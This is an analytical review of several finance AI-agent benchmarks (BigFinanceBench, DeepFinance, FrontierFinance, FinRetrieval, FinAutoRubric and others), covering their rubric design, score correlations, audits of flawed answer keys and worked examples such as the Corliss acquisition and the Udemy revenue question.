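Other models ran out of steps. In about a third of their attempts, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each used all 50 steps without submitting an answer. The judges could still give such an attempt points for the figures it had found, although a manager would have received no answer.

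### What a correlation of 0.94 supports

Across the ten models, the rubric score was on average 16 points higher than final-answer accuracy. Rogo describes this as "Final answers under-credit the work by 16 points". But the size of the gap depends partly on how the rubrics distribute points. If every rubric gave all its points to the final answer, the gap would vanish, and if they gave more to the early steps, it would grow. The gap shows that agents often complete part of the work, but it doesn't measure how useful that part is.

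The two measures rank the models similarly. Their correlation is 0.94, and the same model scores higher on both in 41 of the 45 pairs. Three of the four exceptions involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fourth is between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, whose rubric scores are nearly identical.

This is a good argument for simpler scoring. A buyer who only wants to know which model is better could compare final answers and skip the 15,656 criteria. The judges also agree more closely on final answers. Their accuracy scores never differed by more than 1.3 points for any model, while the Claude judge's rubric score for GPT-5.5 was 5.3 points higher than the Gemini judge's. One judge ranked GPT-5.5 first on the rubric, and the other ranked it third.

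The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. GPT-5.4 Mini is far below the other models on both measures, and without it the correlation falls to 0.88. The measures also overlap, because the final answer earns points in the rubric (10 of 32 in the Udemy question). A correlation between ten averages is also little evidence about individual answers. A model that half-finishes every question could have the same average as one that completes half of them and fails the rest, but only the second would be of much use to an analyst.

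Rubrics measure performance more precisely than final-answer accuracy because partial credit distinguishes between attempts that would otherwise all be marked wrong. The margin of error was at most 2.3 points for rubric scores and 3.1 for final-answer scores. A benchmark that scores only final answers would need about 1.8 times as many questions to match the rubric's precision.

The rubric's clearest contribution is to show what kind of work an agent did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer accuracy was 8.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, but its rubric score was 2.3 points lower. Rogo's explanation is that Pro often gives confident answers without completing the process, while Flash works more methodically. Alternatively, Pro may have done more of the work in its private reasoning, which the judges could not see. Either would make the answer harder for an analyst to check, but only an incomplete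 process would make the answer itself less reliable.

### Errors before the arithmetic

The researchers sorted the criteria into three stages by the verb each begins with. Retrieval criteria start with verbs such as "identifies", definition criteria with "defines" or "assumes", and calculation criteria with "calculates" or "adjusts". Calculation criteria account for 63% of all points, retrieval 30% and definition 6%.

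The models scored lowest on calculation, but this is misleading because a retrieval error can also lose calculation points. On the Udemy question, the agent that used 93% made a retrieval error and no arithmetic error, but most of the points it lost were for calculation.

To separate calculation from the earlier steps, the researchers looked only at attempts that had earned every retrieval and definition point. In those attempts, nine of the ten models earned between 84.1% and 87.6% of the calculation points. The models differed much more in how often they got that far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 444 times and Claude Opus 4.7 440 times, compared with 181 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference between models therefore arises before the arithmetic, when the agent chooses a source, period or definition. This matches FinanceBench, where systems given the right pages did much better than those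 that had to find them.

There are two reasons for caution. Attempts that earned full marks for retrieval and definition are more likely to be on easy questions, and each model earned those marks on a different mix of questions. When the researchers compared models on the same questions, the differences in calculation were still small, at most 5.1 points, while variation between questions was about ten times as large. Sorting criteria by verb is also rough. A criterion that begins with "adjusts" counts as calculation, but deciding to make the adjustment may be the hardest judgment in the question. Even after earning full marks for retrieval and definition, the models lost about one calculation point in seven.

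For a company that builds such systems, this suggests working on search and definitions before arithmetic. Rogo also found that GPT-5.5 did best on capital structure and mergers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on earnings quality, and Claude Opus 4.7 on private capital and forecasting. Choosing the model by the type of task and source raised the rubric score by 4.5 points over the best single model. Picking the best of the ten models for each question would have raised it by 13.2 points, but that requires knowing the scores in advance, and some of the gain would come from lucky runs.

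Rogo advises customers to invest in software that sends each question to a suitable model. The figures give this advice some support, but it also favors Rogo, which sells software built on other companies' models.

### What the admission rules leave out

BigFinanceBench includes only difficult questions with objective answers. A question counted as difficult if Rogo's own agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini failed it when the question's writer tried it. This keeps the benchmark from becoming too easy too soon, but it also makes the scores low by design. The 58.8% score therefore does not estimate how an agent would do on an ordinary day's questions, many of which the systems could already answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to match how often analysts face each kind of task.

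The filter may also have affected the ranking. It removed questions that Rogo's agent could answer, and OpenAI has said that Rogo uses fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models. The benchmark may therefore underrepresent questions that OpenAI's models answer easily, although GPT-5.5 still had the best final-answer accuracy.

Reviewers also rejected questions that were hard only because they repeated a simple lookup across many companies or years. This keeps the focus on expertise, but analysts do many such lookups when they compare a company with its peers, and agents make mistakes on them. Finance Agent's comparables category is closer to that work.

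The second condition, objectivity, excludes more. Any expert using a legitimate method had to reach the same answer, which rules out matters of opinion, such as whether to keep a stock. Question writers also had to state any non-obvious assumption. The Udemy question states both of its assumptions, and they matter more than anything the agent looks up. With a 97% rate, revenue grows only if new customers bring in more than $15.8 million. The agent has no reason to check whether the assumed $25 million is realistic, as an analyst would want to.

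The same rule would change the question about Harrow's dividend. The author would have to tell the agent to remove the cash from selling invoices, or at least define free cash flow that way. The agent would then only have to find the amount, although an analyst's main contribution was to notice the invoice sales.

Some questions do leave the agent to discover an accounting issue. One asks whether the 2024 adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and tax) of $410.5 million at Dayforce, a maker of payroll software, is overstated if the cost of developing software is treated as a real expense. Dayforce records much of that cost as an asset and spreads it over later years as amortization. The agent has to find that management adds the amortization back, so the adjusted figure includes none of the capitalized cost. The reference answer subtracts the year's spending of $90.1 million to get $320.4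 million.

This is much closer to an analyst's work, and the rubric is longer to match, with 30 criteria worth 91 points. But the question also shows how hard it is to write one with a single answer. An analyst could subtract the year's amortization of that software, $70.7 million, and get $339.8 million, because amortization is the expense the accounts would normally show. The question doesn't specify which measure to use. It also refers to "last year", although the rules prohibit relative dates.

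Rubric authors had a similar standard. They were to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in a perfect answer. This was a rule of thumb, and nobody polled 100 experts. The Dayforce rubric gives 2 points for concluding that a further search is needed, a step that an analyst who already knew where to look would never write down. Audits of the answer keys are needed to determine whether the weights and reference answers are generally sound.

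## DeepFinance: recommending a price from conflicting files

BigFinanceBench leaves out matters of opinion, such as whether to buy or sell. *DeepFinance*, which Julius Research published in November 2026, requires the agent to make a recommendation and defend it using a folder of conflicting records. The tasks come from private equity, where funds buy whole companies, and from investment banking, where banks advise on such deals. Most of the evidence is private, so the agent works mainly from ledgers, contracts and emails instead of SEC filings.

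### Twenty-one long assignments

The 21 tasks are of four kinds: valuing a company, investigating its records before a purchase (due diligence), setting the terms of a loan or investment (underwriting), and building a financial model. Each task takes a professional 27.1 hours on average. It comes with a request of about 240 words and a data room, which is the collection of records a buyer or lender works from. The average data room has 19 files, including spreadsheets, contracts, chat logs and meeting notes. Julius used real records and removed the identifying details. People from firms such as J.P. Morgan, UBS and Evercore wrote and reviewed the tasks.

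The rubrics average 84 criteria per task, in three categories. Output criteria check the figures and conclusions. Workflow criteria check whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, and judgment criteria check whether that evidence supports the agent's assumptions and decisions. As in BigFinanceBench, graders also see a record of the agent's work and can give credit for a sound step that leads to a wrong figure. The score is the unweighted share of criteria met.

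### The Corliss request

In the task that Julius describes in detail, a fund called Pinecrest is thinking of buying a company called Corliss, and its investment committee meets that afternoon. Declan, who seems to negotiate for the sellers, wants "$50.50" at completion, the day the buyer pays and takes over, and another "$3.00" later if two new parts, known as Quarrie, both go into production. The agent has to realize that these figures are in millions. A manager asks how much the fund would pay at completion and in total under Declan's terms, and what price to recommend to the committee.

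The data room has 18 files. They include the closing ledger, management's figures, signed contracts, the rights attached to each kind of share, debt schedules for two similar companies, and the fund's rules for pricing a deal. There are also four emails, an export of the deal team's chat, and somebody's earlier calculations.

The agent first has to reconcile the ledger with the supporting records, which gives revenue of $42.880 million and EBITDA of $7.180 million for 2025. Then it has to decide which customer programs count toward "sustainable" EBITDA. The Quarrie parts count only if the chance that both go into production is at least 80%. Both need the same approval from a quality board (95% likely), and then each has to pass its own field trial (90% likely):

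0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 76.95%

Quarrie therefore adds nothing to earnings. An agent that left out the approval would get 81%, and one that looked at each part separately would get 85.5%, so both would wrongly include Quarrie. An agent that counted the shared approval twice would get 73.1% and correctly exclude Quarrie, but its reasoning would be slightly wrong.

Next, the agent values Corliss from the prices of similar companies. One of them, Ellery, has a financial year that ends in March, so the agent has to build a calendar year from its reports, much as the analyst did for Harrow's latest twelve months. The group's median value is 8.735 times EBITDA.

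| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Sustainable EBITDA | 7.520 |
| Value of the business at 8.735 times EBITDA | 65.684 |
| Minus net debt | 11.290 |
| Minus working capital adjustment | 0.517 |
| Value of the shares | 53.877 |

This $53.877 million is the most that Pinecrest may pay. One file contains a higher figure, "Owen's 56", which the rubric requires the agent to reject as the limit.

A group of shareholders called Hale must receive $18.5 million in cash at completion, and the share rights determine how much of any price goes to them. The terms of the sale let the buyer choose the completion date, which affects the price it needs to offer. If Pinecrest completes on April 1, 2026, after the third anniversary of an earlier share issue, a lower total price would still give the Hale group its $18.5 million, presumably because some shareholders' rights change on that anniversary.

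| Offer ($ million) | Paid at completion | Expected later payment | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cash, before the anniversary | 52.058 | 0 | 52.058 |
| All cash, April 1 | 50.803 | 0 | 50.803 |
| Declan's terms, April 1 | 50.603 | 2.308 | 52.911 |

The expected later payment is 76.95% of $3 million, or about $2.31 million. The reference solution recommends offering $50.803 million in cash on April 1, with no Quarrie payment. Declan's terms save $0.2 million at completion but could lead to a $3 million payment later, so they would be cheaper only if the chance of that payment were below about 7%. His figure of $50.50 million would also be too low to give the Hale group its cash.

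### Results for 22 model configurations

Julius tested 22 configurations from 12 AI labs. Each made ten attempts at every task, in software that its users would normally choose, such as Claude Code for the Claude models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% | 49.5–66.2% | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.8% | 46.2–64.4% | $8.63 |
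| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.6% | 46.0–63.9% | $6.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.3% | 46.9–62.2% | $1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | 40.7–51.3% | $12.02 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 44.2% | 38.8–50.3% | $9.41 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 29.8% | 26.1–33.5% | $0.50 |
| Inkling Small | 10.9% | 7.3–14.8% | $0.15 |

The top four models are statistically indistinguishable, even when Julius compares them task by task. Running each task ten times evens out much of the luck in single runs, but there are only 21 tasks, and a different 21 might favor another model. A buyer choosing among the top four could reasonably go by price, which favors GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepFinance also concludes that the gap between the leading labs and the rest is widening, but a single round of scores can't show that.

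The larger differences are more reliable. Inkling 2 Small scored 25 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepFinance, but only 0.3 points below it on the November list of the Finance Agent Benchmark. Long assignments with conflicting records apparently separate models that score almost equally on shorter questions, although the two models ran in different software on DeepFinance, which may explain part of the gap.

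### Correct sums on the wrong inputs

Agents often did the arithmetic correctly after choosing the wrong figures. In a lending task, they followed the right steps to calculate how much a company could borrow but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a drug royalty task, they applied the payment caps and milestone rules correctly to a sales forecast that omitted a sales channel.

The agents also rarely questioned an assumption in the files, or looked for a better option, unless the request told them to. When a finance chief and an analyst disagreed, they made little effort to work out who was right. Kanokogi (2026) describes similar weaknesses in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, published by CFA Institute. Kanokogi argues that agents process financial information quickly but may miss inconsistent assumptions and the management claims that experienced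 analysts know to doubt.

The clearest example in DeepFinance is an acquisition in which a later closing date lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. The frontier models missed this saving in every attempt, though in several they found the buyer's right to choose the date. The amount matches Corliss, where choosing April 1 lowers the price from $52.058 million to $50.803 million.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Investor's Last Exam*, also found that systems can gather the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One of the benchmark's 86 investment research assignments was about whether the electricity company AEP needed less outside funding because its operating cash flow had risen. That cash flow rose by $750 million, but investment spending rose by $1,255 million, so the shortfall grew by $505 million. All eleven systems found the reported figures, but only five reached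 the right conclusion about funding.

### What the missed saving costs in points

In the Corliss task, each of the 136 criteria is worth 0.7% of the score. Julius has published nine of them, including one for sustainable EBITDA ($7.51 million to $7.53 million) and one for the recommended price ($50.80 million to $50.81 million). These points have little to do with the amount of money involved, as a comparison of two hypothetical agents shows.

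Suppose one agent forgets to adjust EBITDA and uses the reconciled $7.180 million. It then values the shares at

7.180 × 8.735 − 11.290 − 0.517 = $50.910 million

This is almost $3 million too low, but still above $50.803 million, so the agent can make the right offer. The agent fails the EBITDA criterion. The other agent gets every earnings figure right but overlooks the completion date. It offers $52.058 million, which costs the fund $1.255 million, and fails the price criterion. The agents lose the same number of points on these two criteria.

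Each would fail other criteria too, and the first might easily fail more, because its mistake comes early, like the wrong renewal rate in the Udemy question. DeepFinance warns that the number of failed checks is not the number of separate reasoning mistakes. If ten of the 136 criteria depended on the completion date, finding the saving would raise an agent's score by 7.4 points on this task and by 0.35 points on the whole benchmark. A 0.35-point gain would be too small to notice, because the interval around GPT-6 Astra's score is almost 17 points wide.

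There are still reasons to count criteria equally. A wrong valuation that does no harm today could do harm later, if Declan asked for $52 million and the fund walked away because it believed Corliss was worth less. If criteria were weighted by the money at stake, the largest deals would also dominate the benchmark. And a committee needs to check how an analyst reached a figure, even when the figure is right. Lozovoy (2026) likewise argues in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* that trustworthy analysis depends on traceable sources, clear rules and visible gaps. The score is useful for measuring how much of a well-documented analysis the agent produced, but it is a poor guide to how much the agent's advice would cost a client.

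### A loan just inside its limit

Small errors can matter more than large ones when a decision depends on a threshold. Loan agreements often include covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet. A common one limits debt to a multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender may be able to demand its money back or charge for a waiver.

Suppose a company owes $398 million, its earnings are $100 million and its limit is 4.00 times earnings. Its ratio is 3.98, so it complies. An agent that misreads earnings as $99.2 million is off by 0.8%, which Number Match, the T²-RAGBench scoring rule, would accept because it allows 1%. But 398 / 99.2 is 4.01, and the agent reports a breach. The ratio is also within 1% of the right one, so both figures would pass. These are three such cases with the same limit:

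| Debt, $ million | True earnings | Earnings as read | True ratio | Ratio as read | 1% tolerance | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 100 | 99.2 | 3.98 | 4.01 | Pass | Wrong: false alarm |
| 402 | 100 | 100.8 | 4.02 | 3.99 | Pass | Wrong: missed breach |
| 250 | 100 | 90 | 2.50 | 2.78 | Fail | Right: well within the limit |

A scorer could set the tolerance by the distance to the limit. In the first case, earnings can be understated by at most

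1 − 398 / (4.00 × 100) = 0.5%

before the answer changes, and in the third case by 37.5%. A simpler solution is to add a criterion for whether the company complies and make it a dealbreaker, as Vals AI does with the most important checks in its Finance Agent Benchmark.

Neither method captures the difference between the two wrong answers. A false alarm might cost the company a fee for a waiver it didn't need, while a missed breach might leave it unprepared when the bank calls in the loan. Scoring those errors in dollars would require estimating both costs, and the estimates would differ for the borrower, the bank and a shareholder. Counting criteria avoids the need for these estimates.

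### Weights, labels and repair time

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 600 finance and 500 law questions. Experts weighted each criterion from −10 to +10 by how much it matters, using negative weights for things a good answer should not contain. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose a question about the loan has positive criteria worth 40 points. An answer that earns 32 of them scores 80%. If the answer also wrongly announces a breach, and the rubric deducts 10 points for that, it scores 22/40, or 55%. Deducting points is closer to how a client would react, and it penalizes false statements that would not affect the score on a simple checklist.

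Experts also labeled each PRBench question by the kind of decision and the economic consequence involved, such as creating value, reducing risk or lowering the cost of funding. One example in the definitions is how much debt a company can take on "without breaching covenants". These labels let researchers compare models on particular kinds of decision, but they don't affect the score. Akyürek and colleagues designed the questions to be solvable by reasoning alone, so they need no data room. The best models scored 0.51 out of 1 on all the finance questions and 0.39 on the hardest half.

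Another approach is to mark which criteria are essential. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) has 220 research requests and 11,543 yes-or-no criteria, all written by experts, who labeled a criterion "must-have" if an answer that failed it would be significantly incomplete. The researchers work at Samaya AI, whose own system came first with 56.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 49.2%. The main score counts all criteria equally, and its correlation with scores on the must-have criteria alone was 0.99, so the labels make little difference to which system looks best. Like the 0.94 correlation on BigFinanceBench, this is stronger evidence about how systems rank than about the quality of any single answer.

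The number of criteria in FrontierFinance also depends on how many facts there are to list. A question about what profit guidance Delta Air Lines gave in one earnings call has 37 criteria, while a much harder one, about a new partner of Nike's and the revenue at stake for several companies, has 21. FrontierFinance averages the scores by question, so the Delta question doesn't count for more, but within a question the criteria for easy facts can outnumber those for difficult judgment. The paper also acknowledges that if two analysts screening for investment ideas gave equally valid answers, the one whose answer overlapped more with the rubric would score higher.

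A different benchmark with the same name, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), asks for 25 complete financial models, such as the spreadsheet for a company takeover. Its rubric takes off more points for mistakes that would take a person longer to fix, so it accounts for the reviewer's time but not for the money a bad deal could lose. On the ten tasks that experts graded, human professionals averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The graders thought that one of the ten human models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus's would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. A manager might find those counts more useful than the percentages.

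### Whether a summary leads to the same decision

Analysts increasingly read language-model summaries of filings. These summaries can mislead even when every sentence is accurate. For example, if a summary of Harrow's report included the cash from operations but left out the note about invoice sales, the dividend would look safer than it is.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They had GPT-5.4 mini shorten the management's discussion sections of 300 10-Qs, each to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether it was bad, neutral or good news for the stock. Each model read every text three times, and the researchers averaged the results. They counted a "flip" when the most likely judgment differed between the original and the summary.

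The judgment flipped for 31.5% of the summaries, compared with 7.0% when the models read the original again. Caveats and comparisons made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. Adding the missing caveats and comparisons back to summaries that had caused a flip restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of random or routine facts. Telling the summarizing model to keep caveats lowered the flip rate to 21.2%.

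This test needs no answer key because the original document supplies the standard. But the original may lead a model to a bad decision, and a summary that led to the same decision would pass. Models also made all the judgments, so the flip rate doesn't show how often a human analyst would change their mind. The rate also counts every flip equally, whether the holding is worth $1 million or $100 million.

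### Scoring against what happened next

The most direct way to judge a decision is by its outcome. Investor's Last Exam (Jiang et al.) gives the agent only documents available before a set date, then scores its forecasts against what companies later reported. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 68.1 out of 100, but on the criteria that depended on later results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led with 40.3 to Astra's 37.7. In an assignment about Tesla, three systems earned every point for their supporting analysis and none for their forecasts.

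The researchers also simulated trades on 20 of the assignments, buying a stock if the agent's forecast was above analysts' estimates and betting against it if the forecast was below. Hunyuan 4 Preview, sixth in the overall ranking, made the highest return, 8.50%. Qwen 3.8 Max, fifth overall, made 1.67%, the lowest of the ten systems listed.

The simulation included too few trades to show that Hunyuan is the best investor. They covered eleven companies and 13 disclosures over a few months. If the simulation had split its money evenly over the 13 disclosures, a 20% jump in one stock would have changed the total return by about 1.5 points, nearly the whole difference between second place and fifth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that market noise can make a sound analysis look wrong. Telling skill from luck would require many more decisions over several years.

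Outcome scoring also works only if the agent cannot look up the outcome. When GPT-6 Astra did the same tasks using the open web, 57% of its attempts included sources from after the cutoff. In one case, it searched for pages from before March 24, 2026 but got one dated July 2 with the Tesla deliveries it was supposed to forecast. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has no forecasting questions, which avoids this problem but means it does not test foresight.

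### Complete files and nobody to ask

DeepFinance avoids the noise of real outcomes by judging a recommendation on the evidence available at the time. But the recommendation is correct only under the rules in the files. Declan asked for $50.50 million plus a payment worth about $2.3 million on average, and the reference solution offers him about $2 million less in total, which he might refuse. An experienced dealmaker might recommend a slightly higher price to avoid losing Corliss, but that price would fall outside the rubric's narrow range and be marked wrong.

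An analyst could settle some of this by asking the manager how Declan was likely to react, or whether the fund minded waiting until April. The agents could not, because Julius switched off the tool for asking the user questions so that every run could finish by itself. An agent has to choose between conflicting records, which few other benchmarks test. But reviewers made sure that the files were sufficient, so an agent never has to tell a client that it needs more information.

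The paper also gives no score for human professionals, so it is hard to tell how far 57.6% is from good work. The experts who built spreadsheets for Krumdick and colleagues scored 77.2%, and a similar group might also fall short of 100% on DeepFinance. The paper doesn't report how closely its graders agree with experts either. Krumdick and colleagues found that a model judge consistently gave AI-built spreadsheets higher marks than human graders did, even with a detailed rubric.

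More tasks would make the scores more precise. *BankerToolBench* (2026) has 100 assignments that represent the work of junior investment bankers. If DeepFinance had 100 tasks as varied as its 21, the uncertainty in GPT-6 Astra's score would shrink from about eight points either way to about four. But at 27 hours per task, a professional would need about 2,100 hours just to work through the 79 new ones once.

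Julius sells an AI tool for data analysis, so it has an interest in how companies judge such tools. Its product is not among the 22 configurations, which removes the most obvious conflict. Still, the people who chose the tasks also decided which steps a good analyst must record. Kanokogi, who passed all three professional exams for investment analysts, recalls developing judgment only afterwards, by facing the market and making painful mistakes. Kanokogi thinks AI has mastered what the profession has written down, but that the critical part is still unwritten. The 136 criteria for Corliss are an attempt to write some of it down for a single deal.

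## FinAutoRubric and the audits: whether the answer keys can be trusted

A benchmark marks an agent's answer wrong when it differs from the answer key, but sometimes the key is wrong. It may contain a mistyped digit, or accept only one of several good answers. Since 2025, several teams have rechecked the keys of the main benchmarks. FinAutoRubric, a system published in September 2026, has language models write the rubrics as well as check them.

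### What the audits found

For *FinanceReasoning*, ten people rechecked four older question sets, including 288 calculation questions from TAT-QA and 795 from FinQA. Two graduate students examined each question, and two holders of the CFA charter, a qualification for investment analysts, settled their disagreements. The team corrected wrong answers and reworded unclear questions, such as one where "the range of" a set of values could mean 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

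Khatuya and colleagues read 100 FinQA answers that their own system got wrong. They traced 7 to a wrong, incomplete or ambiguous question or key, 9 to missing facts and the rest to faulty reasoning. The system missed about a quarter of all FinQA questions, so 7% of its errors is less than 2% of the whole set. The true share of flawed questions and keys is probably higher, because this method can't find a wrong key that the system matched. The share also depends on how the reviewer classifies each error. One question asked how much a company's lease obligations varied between 2011 and 2012, when they fell from $148 million to $124 million. The system answered −24 and the key had 24. The researchers counted this as the system's error, but an analyst might have blamed the question.

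Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) describes a July check of FinanceBench's 150 public questions by a program that uses no language model. Every quoted passage was on the page cited for it. But the reference answers appear in two public files, and the two versions differ by a factor of 100 for 15 of the 51 questions with comparable numbers. One file has 1.9%, for instance, and the other 0.019. A program that scored answers against the second file could mark a correct 1.9% wrong, even though nobody misread a filing. Islam and colleagues graded their 2023 results by hand, which presumably kept the mismatch from affecting them. Number Match, the T²-RAGBench rule that ignores powers of ten, would also have avoided the problem.

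The other audits come from The Agentic Analyst, a newsletter by an unnamed former hedge fund analyst who now competes with Samaya AI, the company behind the 220-question FrontierFinance. The article on FrontierFinance explains that audit in detail. For FinRetrieval and BigFinanceBench, it gives the error rates and describes some of the errors, but doesn't explain how the author checked the answer keys.

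| Benchmark | Source of the check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | *FinanceReasoning* | 288 questions | 19 wrong answers (6.6%), 9 unclear questions |
| FinQA | *FinanceReasoning* | 795 questions | 55 wrong answers (6.9%), 58 unclear questions |
| FinQA | Khatuya and colleagues | 100 answers marked wrong | 7 traced to the key or question |
| FinanceBench | Tesseract Academy | 51 numerical answers | 15 differ 100-fold between two files |
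| FinRetrieval | The Agentic Analyst | Published answers | 2.2% wrong |
| BigFinanceBench | The Agentic Analyst | Public questions | Problems in 12% |
| FrontierFinance | The Agentic Analyst | All 220 keys | Faults in 163 (74%) |

These rates are not comparable, because a FinRetrieval key is a single number, while a FrontierFinance key has 52 criteria on average and counts as faulty if any of them is wrong.

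The BigFinanceBench errors are more surprising, because Rogo's reviewers had tested every rubric. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), who made the benchmark, argue that a financial answer is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit how someone produced it. Their rubric on the debt of the shopping company QVC fails that test. It calculates twelve months of earnings as 576 + 1,103 − 791 = $888 million, then divides the debt by $880 million:

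6,615 / 888 = 7.45

6,615 / 880 = 7.52

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found an answer key that contradicts itself. One criterion requires dividing by 880 and the next requires 7.45, so no consistent answer can meet both. The criteria for net debt conflict in the same way. A strict judge would therefore take 4 of the 36 points off a perfect answer.

### How a few wrong keys change a ranking

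In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents 500 questions that each have one number as the answer, such as a company's inventory on a certain date. Both work at Daloopa, a financial data company, and took the answers from its database. A language model wrote each question from a screenshot of the source document. When agents could query the database, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest with 90.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.6%. With web search alone, Opus scored 19.8% and Gemini 69.2%.

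Kim and Huang had left out figures that no person had checked, but The Agentic Analyst still found transposed digits, a decimal comma read as a decimal point, and a figure that didn't match the filing because the number of shares later changed. The 2.2% error rate means 11 wrong answers. Because the agents searched the same database that supplied the key, an agent could score a point by copying a typing error from it, while an agent that took the correct figure from the filing would be marked wrong.

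If a share e of the answer keys is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly can score at most 1 − e. That is 97.8% on FinRetrieval and 93.4% on the TAT-QA calculation questions that the students rechecked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has scored 95.86% on TAT-QA, so the full test set may have a lower error rate than those questions, or the model may sometimes repeat the key's mistakes.

Wrong keys can also reverse the order of two close systems. In this invented case, systems A and B have the same published scores as Claude and Gemini:

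| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 489 sound questions | 450 | 452 |
| Matches with the 11 wrong keys | 4 | 1 |
| Published score | 454 (90.8%) | 453 (90.6%) |
| True figures given for those 11 questions | 5 | 8 |
| Corrected score | 455 (91.0%) | 460 (92.0%) |

Correcting one key can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions, because one system can lose a point while the other gains one. Eleven wrong keys could therefore move a gap by up to 4.4 percentage points, though the usual effect would be much smaller. Some published gaps are so small that one wrong key could reverse a ranking. On Vals AI's list for version 2 of its Finance Agent Benchmark, second and third place are 0.1 points apart, at 61.44% and 61.34%, and each of the 450 test questions is worth up to 0.22 points.

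Two models changed places after *FinanceReasoning* revised the FinQA questions. DeepSeek-V3 led DeepSeek-R1 by 7 questions out of 795 on the original version, and R1 led by 16 on the revised one. Changes to the answer keys may not be the whole reason, because both models' scores rose by more than 23 points although the team had changed only 14% of the questions. The team had also specified units, signs and decimal places, and cut the permitted error from 1% to 0.2%.

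### Right answers that FrontierFinance would fail

The Agentic Analyst audits FrontierFinance by reading all 220 questions and keys, then running several more checks with language models. It counts 75 keys so faulty that a correct answer would fail. One question asks for the brewer Molson Coors' volume by brand and region, but 52 of the 53 essential data criteria are about net sales. The key for a question on Norwegian Cruise Line has 199 criteria, 191 of which reproduce one analyst's debt model cell by cell. An analyst who made different reasonable assumptions would fail nearly all of them.

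A competitor has a reason to find faults, so the author tested the audit. The author mixed 73 keys that they considered broken with 20 that seemed sound, and hid which were which. For each key, one AI agent argued that it was defective, a second defended it, and a third decided. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the procedure once and Claude Opus 5 ran it again.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
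| Found a problem, of the 73 suspect keys | 67 | 73 | 67 |
| A correct answer would fail, of the 73 | 54 | 29 | 26 |
| Same verdict when repeated, of 20 cases | 11 | 19 | – |

Both models also found problems in the same five of the 20 supposedly sound keys. So there is good evidence that many keys contain faults, but the figure of 75 fatal ones looks too high. A third model, asked to settle the disputes, judged 39 of the 72 cases it completed to be fatal, which would still be about 18% of the benchmark.

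The author also found that all eleven systems on the leaderboard scored worse in the categories with more faulty keys. The faults may have lowered the scores. Another possible explanation is that open-ended questions, such as which companies to screen for, are hard both to answer and to write a fair key for. The author has published every verdict and invited Samaya and others to challenge them.

### How FinAutoRubric writes a rubric

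Expert-written rubrics are also expensive, and new filings can make them out of date. In FinAutoRubric, led by researchers at the finance AI company LinqAlpha, experts write general guidance once, and models apply it to each new question. The guidance has ten principles, such as using only information available at the time and checking that the numbers reconcile. Models turned these into 1,224 reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task, and experts removed duplicates and unnecessary tasks.

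For a new question, GPT-5.6 Sol lists what the question asks for, and a program divides 100 points equally among those requests before any research begins. GPT-5.6 Sol then looks up or calculates each expected value, using only sources published by a cutoff date. Claude Opus 5, from a different company, reopens the sources, repeats the calculations and sends back anything that fails. It then reviews the balance of the whole rubric. The program checks that the points add up to 100 and that more than half of them are for the requested results. If a draft cannot pass, a person takes over.

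One question asks what share of Texas Roadhouse's capital spending went to its Bubba's 33 restaurants, as a simple average over five quarters. The filings have no table for the fourth quarter of 2024, so the model subtracted the first 39 weeks from the full year:

| Quarter | Bubba's 33, $ thousand | Whole company, $ thousand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 6,735 | 91,061 | 7.4% |
| Q4 2024 | 38,557 − 25,268 = 13,289 | 354,341 − 246,539 = 107,802 | 12.3% |
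| Q1 2025 | 12,959 | 77,389 | 16.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 12,949 | 92,523 | 14.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 10,797 | 128,896 | 8.4% |
| Simple average | | | 11.8% |

The first draft of the rubric gave all 100 points for the correct answer, 11.8%. The reviewing model flagged that a single arithmetic slip would then lose all the points, so the final rubric gives 60 points for the answer, 20 for the choice of quarters and averaging method, and 20 for the subtraction.

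### Comparison with expert rubrics

Lee and colleagues used both the expert rubric and the generated one to score the same eight models' answers to questions from three benchmarks. They measured how closely the two rubrics' rankings of the answers agreed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A tau of 0.62 means that, ties aside, the rubrics put about 81% of pairs of answers in the same order.

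| Benchmark | Questions | Tau | Average difference in score | Expert criteria matched, including the value | Best other generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
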